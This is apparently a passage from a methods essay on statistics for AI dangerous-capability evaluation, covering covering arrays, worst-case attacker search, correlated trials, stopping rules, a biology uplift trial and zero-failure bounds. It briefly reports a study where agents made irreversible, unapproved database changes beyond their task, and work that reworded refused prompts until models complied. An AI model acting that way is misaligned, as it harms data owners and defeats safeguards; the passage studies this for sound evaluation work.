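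NIST's *Number of Interactions Involved in Software Failures* collects six such studies, on software ranging from medical devices to a web browser. The most complex failure in each involved between four and six factors. NIST calls this evidence "certainly not conclusive", and in one of the six the researchers planted the errors themselves. Still, NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* describes testing every combination of four to six factors as "effectively exhaustive", though it adds "within reason!" and notes that nothing guarantees finding every defect. Kacker, Kuhn and Ratliff suggest in *The Relationship Between Software Bug Type and Number of Factors Involved* that bugs that are hard to reproduce tend to involve more interacting factors than simple bugs do.

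There are good reasons to doubt that this pattern carries over to language models. Programmers write code that checks a few conditions at a time, which probably explains why most bugs can be triggered by a combination of just a few. A neural network has no such handwritten checks, and its output can depend on every word of the prompt.

Choosing levels for each factor is also difficult. NIST tells testers to divide each factor into ranges within which the program should behave the same way. In its example of a program that controls access to a building, 4:00 am and 7:03 am belong to the same range because the specification requires the same behavior at both times. No specification requires a language model to respond the same way to all role-play prompts, and one may work where another fails. *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (2026) reworded prompts that two models had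 refused, using controlled changes, and lists those for which human reviewers confirmed that a new wording got the model to comply.

*TestifAI* (2026) points out that combinatorial testing of deep learning systems still assumes that most failures involve few factors. The best direct test of that assumption is in *M3-Test* (Wan and Wang, 2026). They asked four small models 1,500 questions about pictures and disturbed both the picture and the wording. They used five kinds of picture disturbance, such as blur, and five kinds of text disturbance, such as typos, each at four strengths, which makes 400 joint combinations per question. They ran all 400, so they could check afterward what any smaller test would have missed.

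They kept only the questions that a model answered correctly both without disturbance and under each of 40 disturbances to the picture or text alone. The two Qwen models still got 29% and 26% of these questions wrong under at least one combination of picture and text disturbances, although they failed fewer than 0.6% of the combined trials. One Qwen model answered a question correctly under mild blur alone and under mildly garbled text alone, but incorrectly under both together, even though it had passed all 25 tests that combined the strongest disturbances.

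Wan and Wang then compared ways of choosing 25 tests per question, the number in a pairwise array for their four factors (the kind and strength of each disturbance).

| How testers choose the 25 tests | Share of vulnerable questions found, two Qwen models |
|---|---|
| At random | 43% and 44% |
| Pairwise covering array (average of 64) | 53% and 57% |
| Strongest disturbances first | 65% and 68% |
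| Order learned from the other three models | 80% and 80% |

The covering arrays did better than random choice, but even the best of the 64 arrays did worse than the simple rule of testing the strongest disturbances first.

If some pair of levels always caused a given question to fail, every pairwise array would have found that question. The arrays missed 43% to 47% of the vulnerable questions, so the failures on those must depend on three or four of the factors, apart from any randomness in the answers. The 93% for NASA's database is not quite comparable, because Wan and Wang had already removed the easiest failures. Removing single-setting failures from NASA's figures leaves 33% of the total, and pairs account for 26 of those 33 points, or 79%. The arrays' 53% to 57% on the Qwen models is still clearly lower, and part of it was luck.

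Wan and Wang tested small models, with at most 8 billion parameters, and looked for wrong answers rather than dangerous skills. Their results still suggest that capability evaluators would do better to begin with the conditions most favorable to the model and then use records of what worked on other models. A developer that releases several models a year already has such records. These records will be less useful for a capability that no earlier model has shown, because they will contain no successful attempts to elicit it.

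### Random outputs

In a July 2013 memo, DOT&E accepts covering arrays for finding problems in software that always gives the same output for the same input. One run of such software shows whether a combination fails, and DOT&E says statistical power is not a meaningful measure for this kind of test. It does not recommend covering arrays for operational tests of systems whose results vary from run to run, and says they have low power to detect how performance differs between conditions.

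The 28-run array shows why, because each level of each factor appears in only seven runs. Suppose an evaluator compares the seven runs that had a debugger to the seven that had no tools, and three of the fourteen succeed, all with the debugger. If tools made no difference, all three successes would fall in the same group about one time in five. The average over all 28 runs is no more useful, because O'Brien warns that a success rate needs independent and interchangeable trials, and the trials in an array differ by design.

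An evaluator could use the array only to find a success and measure it afterward. This works well if a success turns up. The evaluator can then repeat that combination to estimate how reliable it is, and change one factor at a time to see which ones matter. If the original combination succeeds half the time and the changed factor doesn't matter, five straight failures would happen only about 3% of the time. Testing one change to each of the eight factors, with five runs per change, would take 40 runs.

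An array can include the right conditions and still miss a capability, because the model may succeed in only some runs. Opus 5 built a working exploit in just over half of its Firefox trials, so an array that included the right conditions only once would have missed that capability almost half the time. If a pair of levels lets the model succeed in only 10% of runs, an array that includes the pair once will miss the capability 90% of the time, even though it covers every pair.

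Evaluators can fix this by repeating the whole array. For a 95% chance of catching a pair with a 10% success rate, the pair has to appear 29 times, which takes 29 × 28 = 812 runs. For a pair with a 50% success rate, five repetitions, or 140 runs, are enough. So DOT&E is right about a single pass through the array, but evaluators can overcome its objection if they can run enough repetitions. This is often practical for short questions, but often impractical for agent tasks that run for hours or trials with human participants.

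Repeating tests does not help if the array leaves out the combination that causes the failure. When Wan and Wang reran the joint failures of the two Qwen models, about 90% recurred, partly because they had set the models to pick the most probable word fragment at each step. Randomness therefore explains little of what their arrays missed, and running the same 25 tests again would have found few of the remaining failures.

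### Sampling by expected use

Covering arrays ignore how often each condition occurs in practice. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, argues that without that information, results from combinatorial tests are not valid for AI systems. His example is a program that correctly identifies 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. Its measured accuracy is 94% on a test set of 900 cats and 100 dogs, but 86% on one of 100 cats and 900 dogs. Wiesbrock puts the ratio of dogs to cats in Germany at about 3 to 4, so the accuracy there would be 90.7%.

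If condition k makes up a share wₖ of real use and the system succeeds at rate pₖ in it, the overall success rate is the sum of wₖpₖ over all conditions. Either tester can put the German shares into this formula and get about 90.7% without starting again.

Reweighting makes the estimate less precise, though. For the tester with 100 dogs, the dogs make up 43% of the final figure but only 10% of the pictures, so the estimate is about as precise as one from 325 pictures in the right proportions. Reweighting also can't make up for a condition that the tester left out entirely.

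For a complicated environment, the hard part is determining the shares. Wiesbrock's method, which he demonstrates on automatic trains, starts with a structured description of everything the system might encounter. Experts specify how common each feature is and how some features depend on others, such as temperature on season. An algorithm then computes a full probability model, and testers can draw representative cases from it.

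The operator of a chatbot could build such a *usage profile* partly from its logs. This would be a good way to estimate how often the chatbot gives ordinary users wrong medical advice, or how often its safeguards block harmless work. If 2% of requests are about computer security and the classifiers wrongly block 5% of those, these errors affect about one request in a thousand.

### When an attacker chooses the input

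Weighting results by a usage profile understates the risk when someone is looking for the worst case. Suppose a model helps build a weapon in 80% of attempts under one unusual combination of conditions, and never otherwise. If that combination makes up one in a million ordinary requests, the reweighted rate is 0.8 per million. An attacker who knows the combination will use nothing else, and will succeed 80% of the time.

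For such an attacker, the largest pₖ is what matters, and a weighted average can never exceed it. The evaluator can't just report the largest rate in the test either, because the attacker may find a condition that the evaluator didn't try. A high rate in one tested condition proves that the danger is at least that great, but low rates in all the tested conditions don't limit how high the rate could be in an untested one.

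Building a separate profile for attackers makes some sense when they are careless or unskilled, because they may never find the best method on their own. But logs show only the attacks that somebody noticed, and the profile can change quickly. Once one skilled person publishes a prompt that works, thousands of novices can copy it, so a condition that appeared in almost none of last month's attacks may appear in most of next month's. Attackers also respond to safeguards, so blocking the most common method makes another one the most common.

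An evaluator therefore needs representative requests from a usage profile to estimate how much safeguards burden ordinary users, and a deliberate search for the worst case to find out what an attacker could achieve. In the search, it makes sense to give most of the runs to conditions that look promising and a smaller share to a covering array, which can catch combinations that nobody thought promising.

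### What an evaluator can claim to have covered

An evaluator who repeated the pairwise array 29 times without a success could write that every possible pair of the 32 listed levels appeared in at least 29 independent trials, and that none succeeded. If some pair is enough to make the model succeed at least 10% of the time, whatever the other factors are, the test had at least a 95% chance of finding it. The result provides much less evidence about successes that need three particular levels together, and none about factors missing from the list, so writing only "we covered the input space" would omit both limits.

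Software testers can partly check their list of factors and levels by seeing which parts of a program ran during a test. According to NIST, a covering array should make every branch of the code run if the testers have chosen the factors and levels properly. If some branches never run, the testers need to revise the list. Nobody has a dependable equivalent for neural networks. Researchers have tried counting how many of a network's neurons a test activates, but Wan and Wang cite later work showing that a higher count doesn't necessarily mean finding more defects.

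Evaluators can still look for signs that a list of factors is poor. They could write several prompts for the same combination of levels. If results vary as much among those prompts as between combinations, the factors explain little of the model's behavior, and covering their levels is of little use. Evaluators could also collect methods that worked on earlier models and try to describe each one using the list. Any method that doesn't fit points to a missing factor or level.

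The invented list above would fail that check. It includes split prompts but has no factor for help from another model. Trajectory Labs needed a weaker model's help to get an exploit out of Fable, so none of the list's 65,536 combinations would have included that attack.

Some safety claims also can't be tested by prompting at all. *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* examined 56 safety claims from system cards and judged that outsiders could test only 29 of them by prompting the model. Eighteen of the other 27 concerned either hidden behavior, such as behavior inside the model, or an evaluation process that outsiders can't check with prompts.

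## How many trials does an evaluation need?

The number of trials an evaluation needs depends on the claim. A single success can show that a model is capable of something, as the exploits by Mythos 5.1 did. Showing that people do better with a model than without it takes more trials, because the evaluator has to compare two success rates and luck affects both.

### Telling 10% from 20%

Suppose novices complete a laboratory task 10% of the time with only the internet, and an evaluator wants to know whether a model raises that rate to 20%. She puts n people in each group and compares the observed success rates.

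If the model makes no difference, both groups have the same true rate, which she takes to be 15%, the average of the two. The observed rate in each group has a variance of 0.15 × 0.85/n. The gap between the observed rates has twice that variance, so its standard deviation is 0.505/√n. To limit false positives to 5%, she reports a difference only if the gap exceeds 1.96 standard deviations, or 0.99/√n.

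If the model raises the rate to 20%, the observed gap will vary around 0.10 with a standard deviation of √(0.1 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.8)/√n, or 0.5/√n. For 80% power, 0.10 must exceed her cutoff of 0.99/√n by 0.84 standard deviations, or 0.42/√n. Solving 0.10 = 0.99/√n + 0.42/√n gives √n = 14.1, so each group needs 199 trials.

The general formula for rates p₁ and p₂ with average p̄ is

n = [a√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + b√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

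where a is 1.96 for 95% confidence or 1.28 for 80%, and b is 0.84 for 80% power. Because the formula divides by the square of the gap, small differences are very expensive to detect.

| Rates to tell apart | Trials per group, 95% confidence | Trials per group, 80% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% and 15% | 686 | 394 |
| 10% and 20% | 199 | 114 |
| 10% and 40% | 32 | 18 |

An evaluation with thirty people per group can detect only a very large effect. Applying the same formula to each level of a condition gives factor-level power for pass-or-fail results.

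### What 80% confidence gives up

Defense tests often use 80% confidence, as the test of the anti-ship weapon did. Lowering confidence from 95% to 80% cuts the number of trials by 43% in the 10%-versus-20% example, but it raises the chance of reporting a difference that doesn't exist from one in twenty to one in five. At 80% confidence, testers who examine ten factors that have no effect should expect about two false alarms.

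Accepting more false alarms to miss fewer defects can be sensible, because a missed defect may kill a crew, while a false alarm may set engineers back a few weeks. If the testers could run only 114 trials per group and kept 95% confidence, their power would fall from 80% to 56%. An AI evaluator looking for early signs of danger has similar reasons to tolerate false alarms.

Accepting lower confidence is much worse when the claim is that a capability is absent, because an error then gives false reassurance. The twenty straight failures in the server example gave an upper bound of 13.9% on the success rate at 95% confidence. At 80% confidence, the bound falls to 7.7%, so a developer could announce that the success rate is below 10% without running another trial.

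### Why repeats are not independent evidence

The sample-size formula assumes that trials are independent. But evaluators of AI agents usually run each task several times, and results on the same task tend to be similar because some tasks are easier than others.

The *intraclass correlation*, ρ, measures this resemblance. It is the correlation between two attempts at the same task, or equivalently the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between tasks. If ρ is 0, another attempt at an old task is as informative as an attempt at a new one, while if ρ is 1, the model always passes or always fails a given task, so attempts after the first add no information.

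Suppose each result has variance σ² and the model makes m attempts at a task. The variance of their average includes m variances of σ² and m(m − 1) covariances of ρσ², all divided by m². This simplifies to

(σ²/m) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The part in square brackets is the *design effect*. Dividing the number of runs by it gives the number of independent runs that would be equally informative.

With 40 tasks, 10 attempts at each and ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, so the 400 runs are worth about 73 independent runs. If the model succeeds in 20% of the runs, an evaluator who treats them as independent will report a margin of error of 3.9 percentage points, when it should be 9.2. More attempts at each task barely help, because even with infinitely many, 40 tasks are worth only 40/0.5 = 80 independent runs. Anthropic's ExploitBench result comes from a sample of almost the same size,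 with 410 runs on 41 flaws.

A ρ of 0.5 is realistic for some agent tests. *No Task Fails Every Time* (Khurdi, 2026) cites a value of 0.48 from the ClawsBench benchmark and calculates 0.21 from new data on agents that damage databases. At 0.21, the 400 runs would give as much information as 138 independent runs. Khurdi cautions against comparing the two values directly, because one describes graded scores and the other a yes-or-no event. An evaluator should estimate ρ from a pilot or earlier results on the same tasks.

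Related questions cause the same problem even if the model answers each only once. Evan Miller of Anthropic measured the effect on two popular benchmarks in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024). DROP has 9,622 questions about 588 passages of text, and its correct standard error was three times the one calculated as if the questions were independent. The questions were therefore equivalent to only about 1,000 independent ones. MGSM has 250 math problems, each in ten languages, and its 2,500 questions were equivalent to about 700 independent ones. Likewise, an evaluator who translates a dangerous request into ten languages shouldn't count the results as ten independent trials.

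The design effect for tasks also does not account for anything that all the tasks share. If a bug in the agent software stops the model from using its debugger, all 400 runs may fail for the same reason.

### New tasks or more repeats?

For a claim about tasks in general, adding new tasks is better than repeating the same ones. In Miller's worked example, which compares two models on 198 questions, the smallest difference the test can reliably detect is about 13 percentage points with one answer per question and about 7.5 with ten. By the same formula, infinitely many answers per question would only reduce it to 6.6, while 1,980 different questions answered once each would reduce it to 4.2.

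But new tasks cost more. A specialist may need weeks to build a realistic cyber task, while another run needs only computing time. If building a task costs C times as much as running it once, the best number of attempts per task is √(C(1 − ρ)/ρ). For C = 25 and ρ = 0.5, this is five. Making twice as many attempts per task would lose little. An evaluation of 40 tasks with ten attempts each is worth 73 independent runs, while 46 tasks with five attempts each, for about the same price, are worth 77.

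Testing whether a model ever does something on a particular task requires repeated runs. Khurdi gave nine models write access to simulated business databases and ran them on twenty tasks, usually 8 or 16 times each, for 2,128 runs in total. A program compared the database before and after each run to check whether the model had made an irreversible change outside the scope of its task.

No model did damage in every run of any task. In the 13 combinations of model and task that produced damage during development, a single run would have missed the damage 80% of the time on average. For the models Khurdi held back for confirmation, the figure was 57.5%, but Khurdi reports this result as underpowered because it is based on five combinations, fewer than the minimum of eight set in advance.

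The true figure for a single run is probably worse than 80%. The calculation included only combinations that did damage in at least one of their runs, so it left out most of those that do damage one time in a hundred. Claude Opus 4.6, the most capable model Khurdi tried, made an unapproved change in 5 of 32 runs on one task. At that rate, an auditor would need 18 runs for a 95% chance of seeing such a change at least once.

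*Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (Broadwater, 2026) also found failures that a few samples can miss. In the first phase, Broadwater sampled each prompt 100 times at each of several settings of *temperature*, which controls how randomly a model picks its words. About 5.5% of the answers failed at temperature 0 and 7.6% at temperature 1.

Broadwater treats every answer as an independent trial. This is reasonable for estimating how often one prompt fails, but it overstates how much the experiment shows about prompts in general. The second phase is planned to have about 225 prompts with 100 answers each at temperature 0. At that setting a model nearly always picks the most probable word, so the answers to a prompt should be very similar. If the correlation between answers to the same prompt (ρ) is 0.9, the 22,500 answers provide only as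 much information as about 250 independent ones. A comparison between temperatures is more reliable because it uses the same prompts at each temperature, so differences between prompts largely cancel out.

### Error bars since 2024

When Miller wrote in 2024, developers mostly published scores without standard errors. Miller asked them to report standard errors, adjust these for related questions, and calculate in advance how large a difference the test could detect. To compare two models, evaluators should average the differences between their scores on each question, which removes much of the variation caused by some questions being harder than others. Miller also warned against lowering the temperature just to get steadier answers, since this changes the behavior the evaluator is trying to measure.

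Most of this advice still holds, but Miller's formula for the interval works only for large tests. It takes the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which assumes that the observed rate follows a normal distribution. With 1 success in 20 trials, the formula gives an interval from −4.6% to 14.6%, although a success rate can't be negative. With no successes, the interval has zero width.

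*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) checked the formula on simulated tests with known success rates. With 100 questions, its 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and they did so less often with fewer questions. The version for related questions also failed when data were scarce. The paper recommends a simple Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, an older formula that works well in small samples. For 1 success in 20, the Wilson interval runs from 0.9% to 23.6%.

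The UK AI Security Institute uses hierarchical models for data with several layers, such as attempts within tasks within domains. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock et al., 2025) describes models in which each task has its own success rate and the rates of related tasks come from a common distribution. The analysis estimates that distribution and the individual rates together, so results on one task inform the estimates for others. According to the paper, this gives stable estimates even with fewer than twenty data points.

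A simplified example shows how this *partial pooling* works. Suppose success rates across tasks average 10%, with ρ = 0.2. If a model succeeds in one of two attempts at a task, the pooled estimate for that task is 23%, not 50%, because the one success may well be luck. If it succeeds in 10 of 20 attempts, the estimate rises to 43%, because 20 attempts provide much more evidence about the task itself.

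Pooling results across tasks helps estimate how often a model succeeds, but it can hide an isolated dangerous skill. If a model fails 39 tasks and succeeds once at the fortieth, pooling lowers the estimated success rate on the fortieth toward the rate on the others. Evaluators should therefore report that success separately and run the task again.

These models also help with thresholds. Luettgau and colleagues give the example of a developer that becomes concerned when a model answers more than 25% of a benchmark's questions correctly. Treating 24.9% as harmless and 25.1% as risky would make little sense. If a model gets 24 of 100 independent questions right, a Bayesian calculation that starts with every rate equally likely gives a 44% probability that its true rate is above 25%. A developer could decide beforehand how high a probability to accept.

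In February 2026, NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* announced guidance that distinguishes *benchmark accuracy*, which is how well a model does on the exact questions in a test, from *generalized accuracy*, which is how well it would do on the larger population of similar questions. Repeating the same questions enough times can determine benchmark accuracy almost exactly, but generalized accuracy stays uncertain until the evaluator adds questions. Two models can therefore differ significantly in one but not the other.

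NIST fitted a related statistical model to results from 22 language models, separating variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question. The language models in one comparison averaged about 83% on both questions about simple tables and questions about logical fallacies. Their results on the table questions were more consistent when a question was repeated, but varied more from one question to the next, than on the fallacy questions. Repeating a question therefore adds less information for the table questions.

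NIST notes that these models can give narrower intervals but need more assumptions. An estimate of generalized accuracy also assumes that the questions represent the larger population of questions. That assumption is doubtful for dangerous capabilities, because evaluators tend to choose tasks that they can grade and run safely.

### Stopping early

Running every task the same number of times can waste runs on tasks whose results are already clear. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes software from the UK AI Security Institute that stops testing once an estimate is precise enough. In nine trial settings, each with about 2,000 planned runs, the software would have cut the number of runs by between 57% and 97%. The average score changed by only 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1.

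Stopping whenever the result looks good, however, makes false reassurance more likely. Suppose a developer wants to show that a model's success rate is below 10%. Twenty-nine straight failures would meet the 5% standard. But the model succeeds once in those 29 trials, so the team calls it a fluke and runs 17 more, because one success in 46 would also meet the standard. If the result still misses the standard, they go on to 61 trials, then 76. The table shows how often a model with a true rate of exactly 10% would pass.

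| Trials so far | Successes allowed | Chance of passing if this is the only look | Chance of passing here for the first time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | 0 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 46 | 1 | 4.8% | 2.5% |
| 61 | 2 | 4.9% | 1.8% |
| 76 | 3 | 4.7% | 1.3% |

Each look alone meets the 5% standard, but together they give the model a 10.3% chance of passing. A team that kept looking forever would eventually get a pass.

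The team can avoid this by planning the looks in advance and dividing the 5% among them. With four looks at 1.25% each, a pass at the first look takes 42 straight failures instead of 29. Stopping at the first success is fine if the evaluator only wants to know whether the model can do the task. It isn't a good way to estimate how often the model succeeds, because a model that happens to succeed on its third attempt would appear to have a 33% success rate.

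Stopping at a chosen precision is safer because it doesn't directly depend on whether the result is welcome. But when the estimated success rate is near zero, the two rules are hard to tell apart, because an unbroken run of failures looks reassuring and also narrows the interval. Pilditch therefore treats the interval as five times wider whenever the estimated rate is below 1%.

In a simplified version, the evaluator starts with every success rate equally likely and stops when a 97% Bayesian interval is less than 5 percentage points wide. If the model keeps failing, she stops after 81 trials, and a model that succeeds 1% of the time has a 44% chance of failing all 81. With the fivefold adjustment, she continues to 416 trials, and the chance of failing them all drops to 1.5%. None of the nine main trial settings triggered this safeguard, because even the lowest success rate was about 5%, so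 Pilditch checked it separately.

### The trial with 153 novices

The 153-person laboratory trial that CSIS cites is a good test of these ideas because it was careful and expensive but still too small. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which recruited people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers. Everyone first had four hours of training in using language models.

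The participants then worked in a laboratory for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Each had up to 39 four-hour sessions and no technical guidance from staff. The main outcome was whether a person completed three tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA, and producing a harmless virus. Together, these tasks represent the core of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

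Hong and colleagues counted each person as one trial, no matter how many attempts that person made, so they did not treat repeated attempts as independent. But the two groups worked in separate spaces, so anything unusual about one space could have affected a whole group.

Based on pilot simulations, the team expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group to finish all three tasks. They planned a one-sided test, which looks only for an improvement, at the 5% level with 90% power. With these figures, and with 1.645 in place of 1.96 and 1.28 in place of 0.84, the formula gives 75 people per group, as the team calculated.

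The tasks were much harder than expected. Only 5 of the 76 people with the internet alone (6.6%) and 4 of the 77 with models (5.2%) finished. The difference was −1.4 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −9.9 to +6.9. The trial therefore gives strong evidence against the 21.6-point improvement that the team had planned to detect.

The main result is much less informative about relative improvement. The model group's success rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. At a starting rate of 6.6%, the upper end would mean that about 17% of novices succeed with a model's help. The interval for the difference uses another formula and puts the ceiling lower, at 13.5%, which is still about double the starting rate. The non-significant main result is therefore compatible with models doubling the number of novices who succeed or considerably reducing it.

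Hong and colleagues acknowledge that the trial was underpowered. Given the 6.6% success rate observed in the internet group, the trial had about 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success, which would raise the rate to about 12%, and 73% power to detect a tripling, which would raise it to about 17%.

The importance of a doubling depends on how much it would change the risk. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a fivefold improvement in a future repeat of the trial with a doubled likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. The interval for the main result excludes a fivefold improvement for these models and participants, but it doesn't exclude a smaller improvement that could still be worrying.

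The results for single tasks were mostly more favorable to the models:

| Task | Change in success rate, percentage points (95% interval) | Ratio of success rates (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | +4.2 (−8.6 to 16.9) | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Growing cells | +13.6 (−1.8 to 28.1) | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Assembling DNA | −2.8 (−14.9 to 9.2) | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
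| Producing the virus | +6.3 (−5.2 to 17.8) | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| Measuring RNA | +3.8 (−5.6 to 13.4) | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |

None of these differences is statistically significant. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 80% of those with models succeeded at growing cells, compared with 62.5% of those without, a difference that is significant at the 5% level (P = 0.025). But the team compared several tasks in two sets of participants without adjusting for the number of comparisons, so this is weaker evidence than a P value of 0.025 would normally provide.

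Because so few people finished, the team also fitted a hierarchical model to all five tasks. They estimated that AI models multiply the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. For the three core tasks together, the estimate was 1.32, compared with an observed ratio of 0.79. Partial pooling reversed the direction of the result because participants with AI models did better on most of the individual tasks. Pooling is reasonable if the tasks have enough in common, but Hong and colleagues chose this analysis after seeing the data.

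The team also broke four of the tasks into 22 steps in total, and at 21 of them, more people in the model group than in the other group reached the step. This is weaker evidence than it sounds because the step results are far from independent. The same people appear at every step, and nobody can reach a late step without passing the earlier ones, so a group that starts ahead will tend to stay ahead. In a separate analysis of how far each person got in each task, the estimated probability that models helped ranged from 81% to 96% across tasks.

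Tests on a computer have found a clearer benefit. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to models raised novices' accuracy on biology questions and coding tasks from about 5% to over 17%. Accuracy more than tripled, a larger improvement than the main result of Hong and colleagues allows, since their interval ends at a ratio of 2.62. The odds of a correct answer were 4.16 times as high with model access, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87.

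By the formula, a new trial would need about 350 people per group to detect a doubling from 6.6% to 13.2% with the same one-sided test and 90% power. That is more than four times as many per group as in the original trial.

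## What does a clean record prove?

Nine of the 153 novices in the laboratory trial finished all three core tasks, so Hong and colleagues had some successes to compare. In many dangerous capability evaluations, the model fails every trial. A clean record puts an upper limit on the model's plausible success rate, but that limit is often higher than people assume, and the record means little if the test would also have missed a capable model.

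### The rule of three

The 13.9% bound for twenty failed break-ins came from setting (1 − p)²⁰ equal to 5%, where p is the model's success rate. For n independent failures in a row, the same calculation gives a 95% upper bound of 1 − 0.05^(1/n). Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 for n instead gives the number of clean trials an evaluator needs to rule out a given rate:

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p), rounded up

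| Success rate to rule out | Clean trials needed, 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

Ruling out a rate ten times lower takes about ten times as many trials. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is about −p, and ln 0.05 is about −3, so the 95% upper bound on p is roughly 3/n. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. It gives 1% for 300 clean trials, which is nearly exact, and 15% for 20, which is a little too high. At 80% confidence the 3 becomes 1.6, and at 99% it becomes 4.6. The rule assumes that the n trials are independent, so 400 failures spread over 40 tasks may be equivalent to no more than 73 independent trials.

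Drug safety researchers use the rule of three for side effects that never appeared in a trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that the rule can make such a side effect look more common than it is. The rule gives only a ceiling, 3/n, so a drug tested on 300 people gets a ceiling of 1% even if it never causes the side effect.

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* tells reviewers who find a study reporting no adverse effects to ask how many patients the researchers studied, for how long, and how thoroughly they looked for harm. The rule of three's upper bound, 3/n, uses only the number of patients. If the doctors never ran the blood test that would have revealed a side effect, 3/n bounds only how often they would notice it without the test.

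### How much depends on the prior

With a 95% Bayesian bound, unlike a confidence bound, there is a 95% chance that the model's true success rate is below the bound. To calculate one, the evaluator has to supply a *prior*, which is how likely she thought each success rate was before the test. If she considers every rate equally likely (a flat prior), n failures in n trials give her a bound of 1 − 0.05^(1/(n + 1)), the same as the 95% confidence bound for n + 1 failures in n + 1 trials.

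The answer depends on the prior. The Jeffreys prior, which statisticians also use when they want to assume as little as possible, puts more weight on rates near 0% and 100%. An evaluator who knows that an earlier model succeeded once in ten attempts might instead count those attempts as if the new model had made them.

| Failures in a row | Confidence bound | Flat prior | Jeffreys prior | Flat prior plus the earlier model's ten attempts |
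|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 39% | 31% | 26% |
| 20 | 13.9% | 13.3% | 9.0% | 14.4% |
| 300 | 0.99% | 0.99% | 0.64% | 1.5% |

After five failures, the bounds range from 26% to 45%. After twenty, a developer who had promised a rate below 10% would meet that promise under the Jeffreys prior but not under the flat one, although both priors are supposed to be neutral. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) warn about this kind of conflicting advice in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* and argue for priors that express what people know. After 300 failures, all the bounds are low, but the highest is still more than twice the lowest.

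The result can also depend almost entirely on the prior. Suppose the evaluator starts with a 50% probability that the model can't do the task at all, and otherwise considers every success rate equally likely. Twenty failures raise that probability to 95.5%, so her 95% upper bound on the success rate is zero. If she had started at 10%, the same failures would have raised it only to 70%. Kerman, a statistician, describes an even more extreme case in which a supposedly noninformative prior makes it almost certain, after a single failure, that the success rate is practically zero.

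A developer who reports a Bayesian bound on a clean record should also publish the prior, and preferably the bound that a more pessimistic prior would give. A confidence bound avoids disputes over the prior, but it also leaves out what people knew before the test.

### Seventeen penetrations in 240 shots

A record that isn't clean can also meet a standard. One success in 46 trials rules out a 10% rate about as well as none in 29. People often find this hard to accept when a success means a bullet going through a soldier's helmet.

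The National Research Council's *Review of Department of Defense Test Protocols for Combat Helmets* (2014) describes how the Army used to test a new design of its Advanced Combat Helmet. Testers took four large helmets, one at room temperature, one hot, one cold and one soaked in seawater, and fired a 9-mm bullet at five places on each. If any of the 20 bullets went through, the design failed. In 2010, DOT&E replaced this with a test of 240 shots at 48 helmets in four sizes, which a design could pass with up to 17 penetrations.

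Louise Slaughter, a member of Congress, wrote to the defense secretary in 2012 that this posed "an unacceptably high risk". Gilmore replied that the level of protection hadn't changed, according to the letters that the National Research Council reprints. Both tests were meant to show with 90% confidence that a helmet stops at least 90% of shots, which DOT&E calls the 90/90 standard. Twenty shots without a penetration fall just short of that standard, because a helmet that lets 10% of bullets through would still stop all 20 about 12% of the time. It takes 22 shots without a penetration to bring that chance below 10%.

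Gilmore's letter contains a small error. It gives the expected number of penetrations for a helmet that exactly meets the standard as about 17, but the correct number is 24 (10% of 240). DOT&E set the limit at 17 so that such a helmet would usually fail.

An *operating characteristic curve* shows a test's chance of passing an item at each possible true failure rate. If the test allows up to c penetrations in n shots and the true penetration rate is p, the chance of passing is the sum of C(n, k) pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ for k from 0 to c, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k shots go through. These are points on the curves for the Army's old test, DOT&E's replacement, and the rule of at most 3 penetrations in 240 that DOT&E adopted after the dispute:

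| True penetration rate | None in 20 | At most 17 in 240 | At most 3 in 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 90% | 100% | 97% |
| 2% | 67% | 100% | 29% |
| 5% | 36% | 94% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 12% | 8% | Under 0.1% |

If 10% is the line between a good helmet and a bad one, the 17-in-240 test is better than the old one because it is less likely to pass a helmet at 10% and almost never fails a helmet at 2%, which the old test rejects a third of the time. Gilmore cared about rejecting good helmets because the services wanted lighter ones for troops in Afghanistan, and a small test could easily reject a lighter design that met the standard. The larger test also covers sizes that the old one left out and lets testers compare hot helmets with cold ones.

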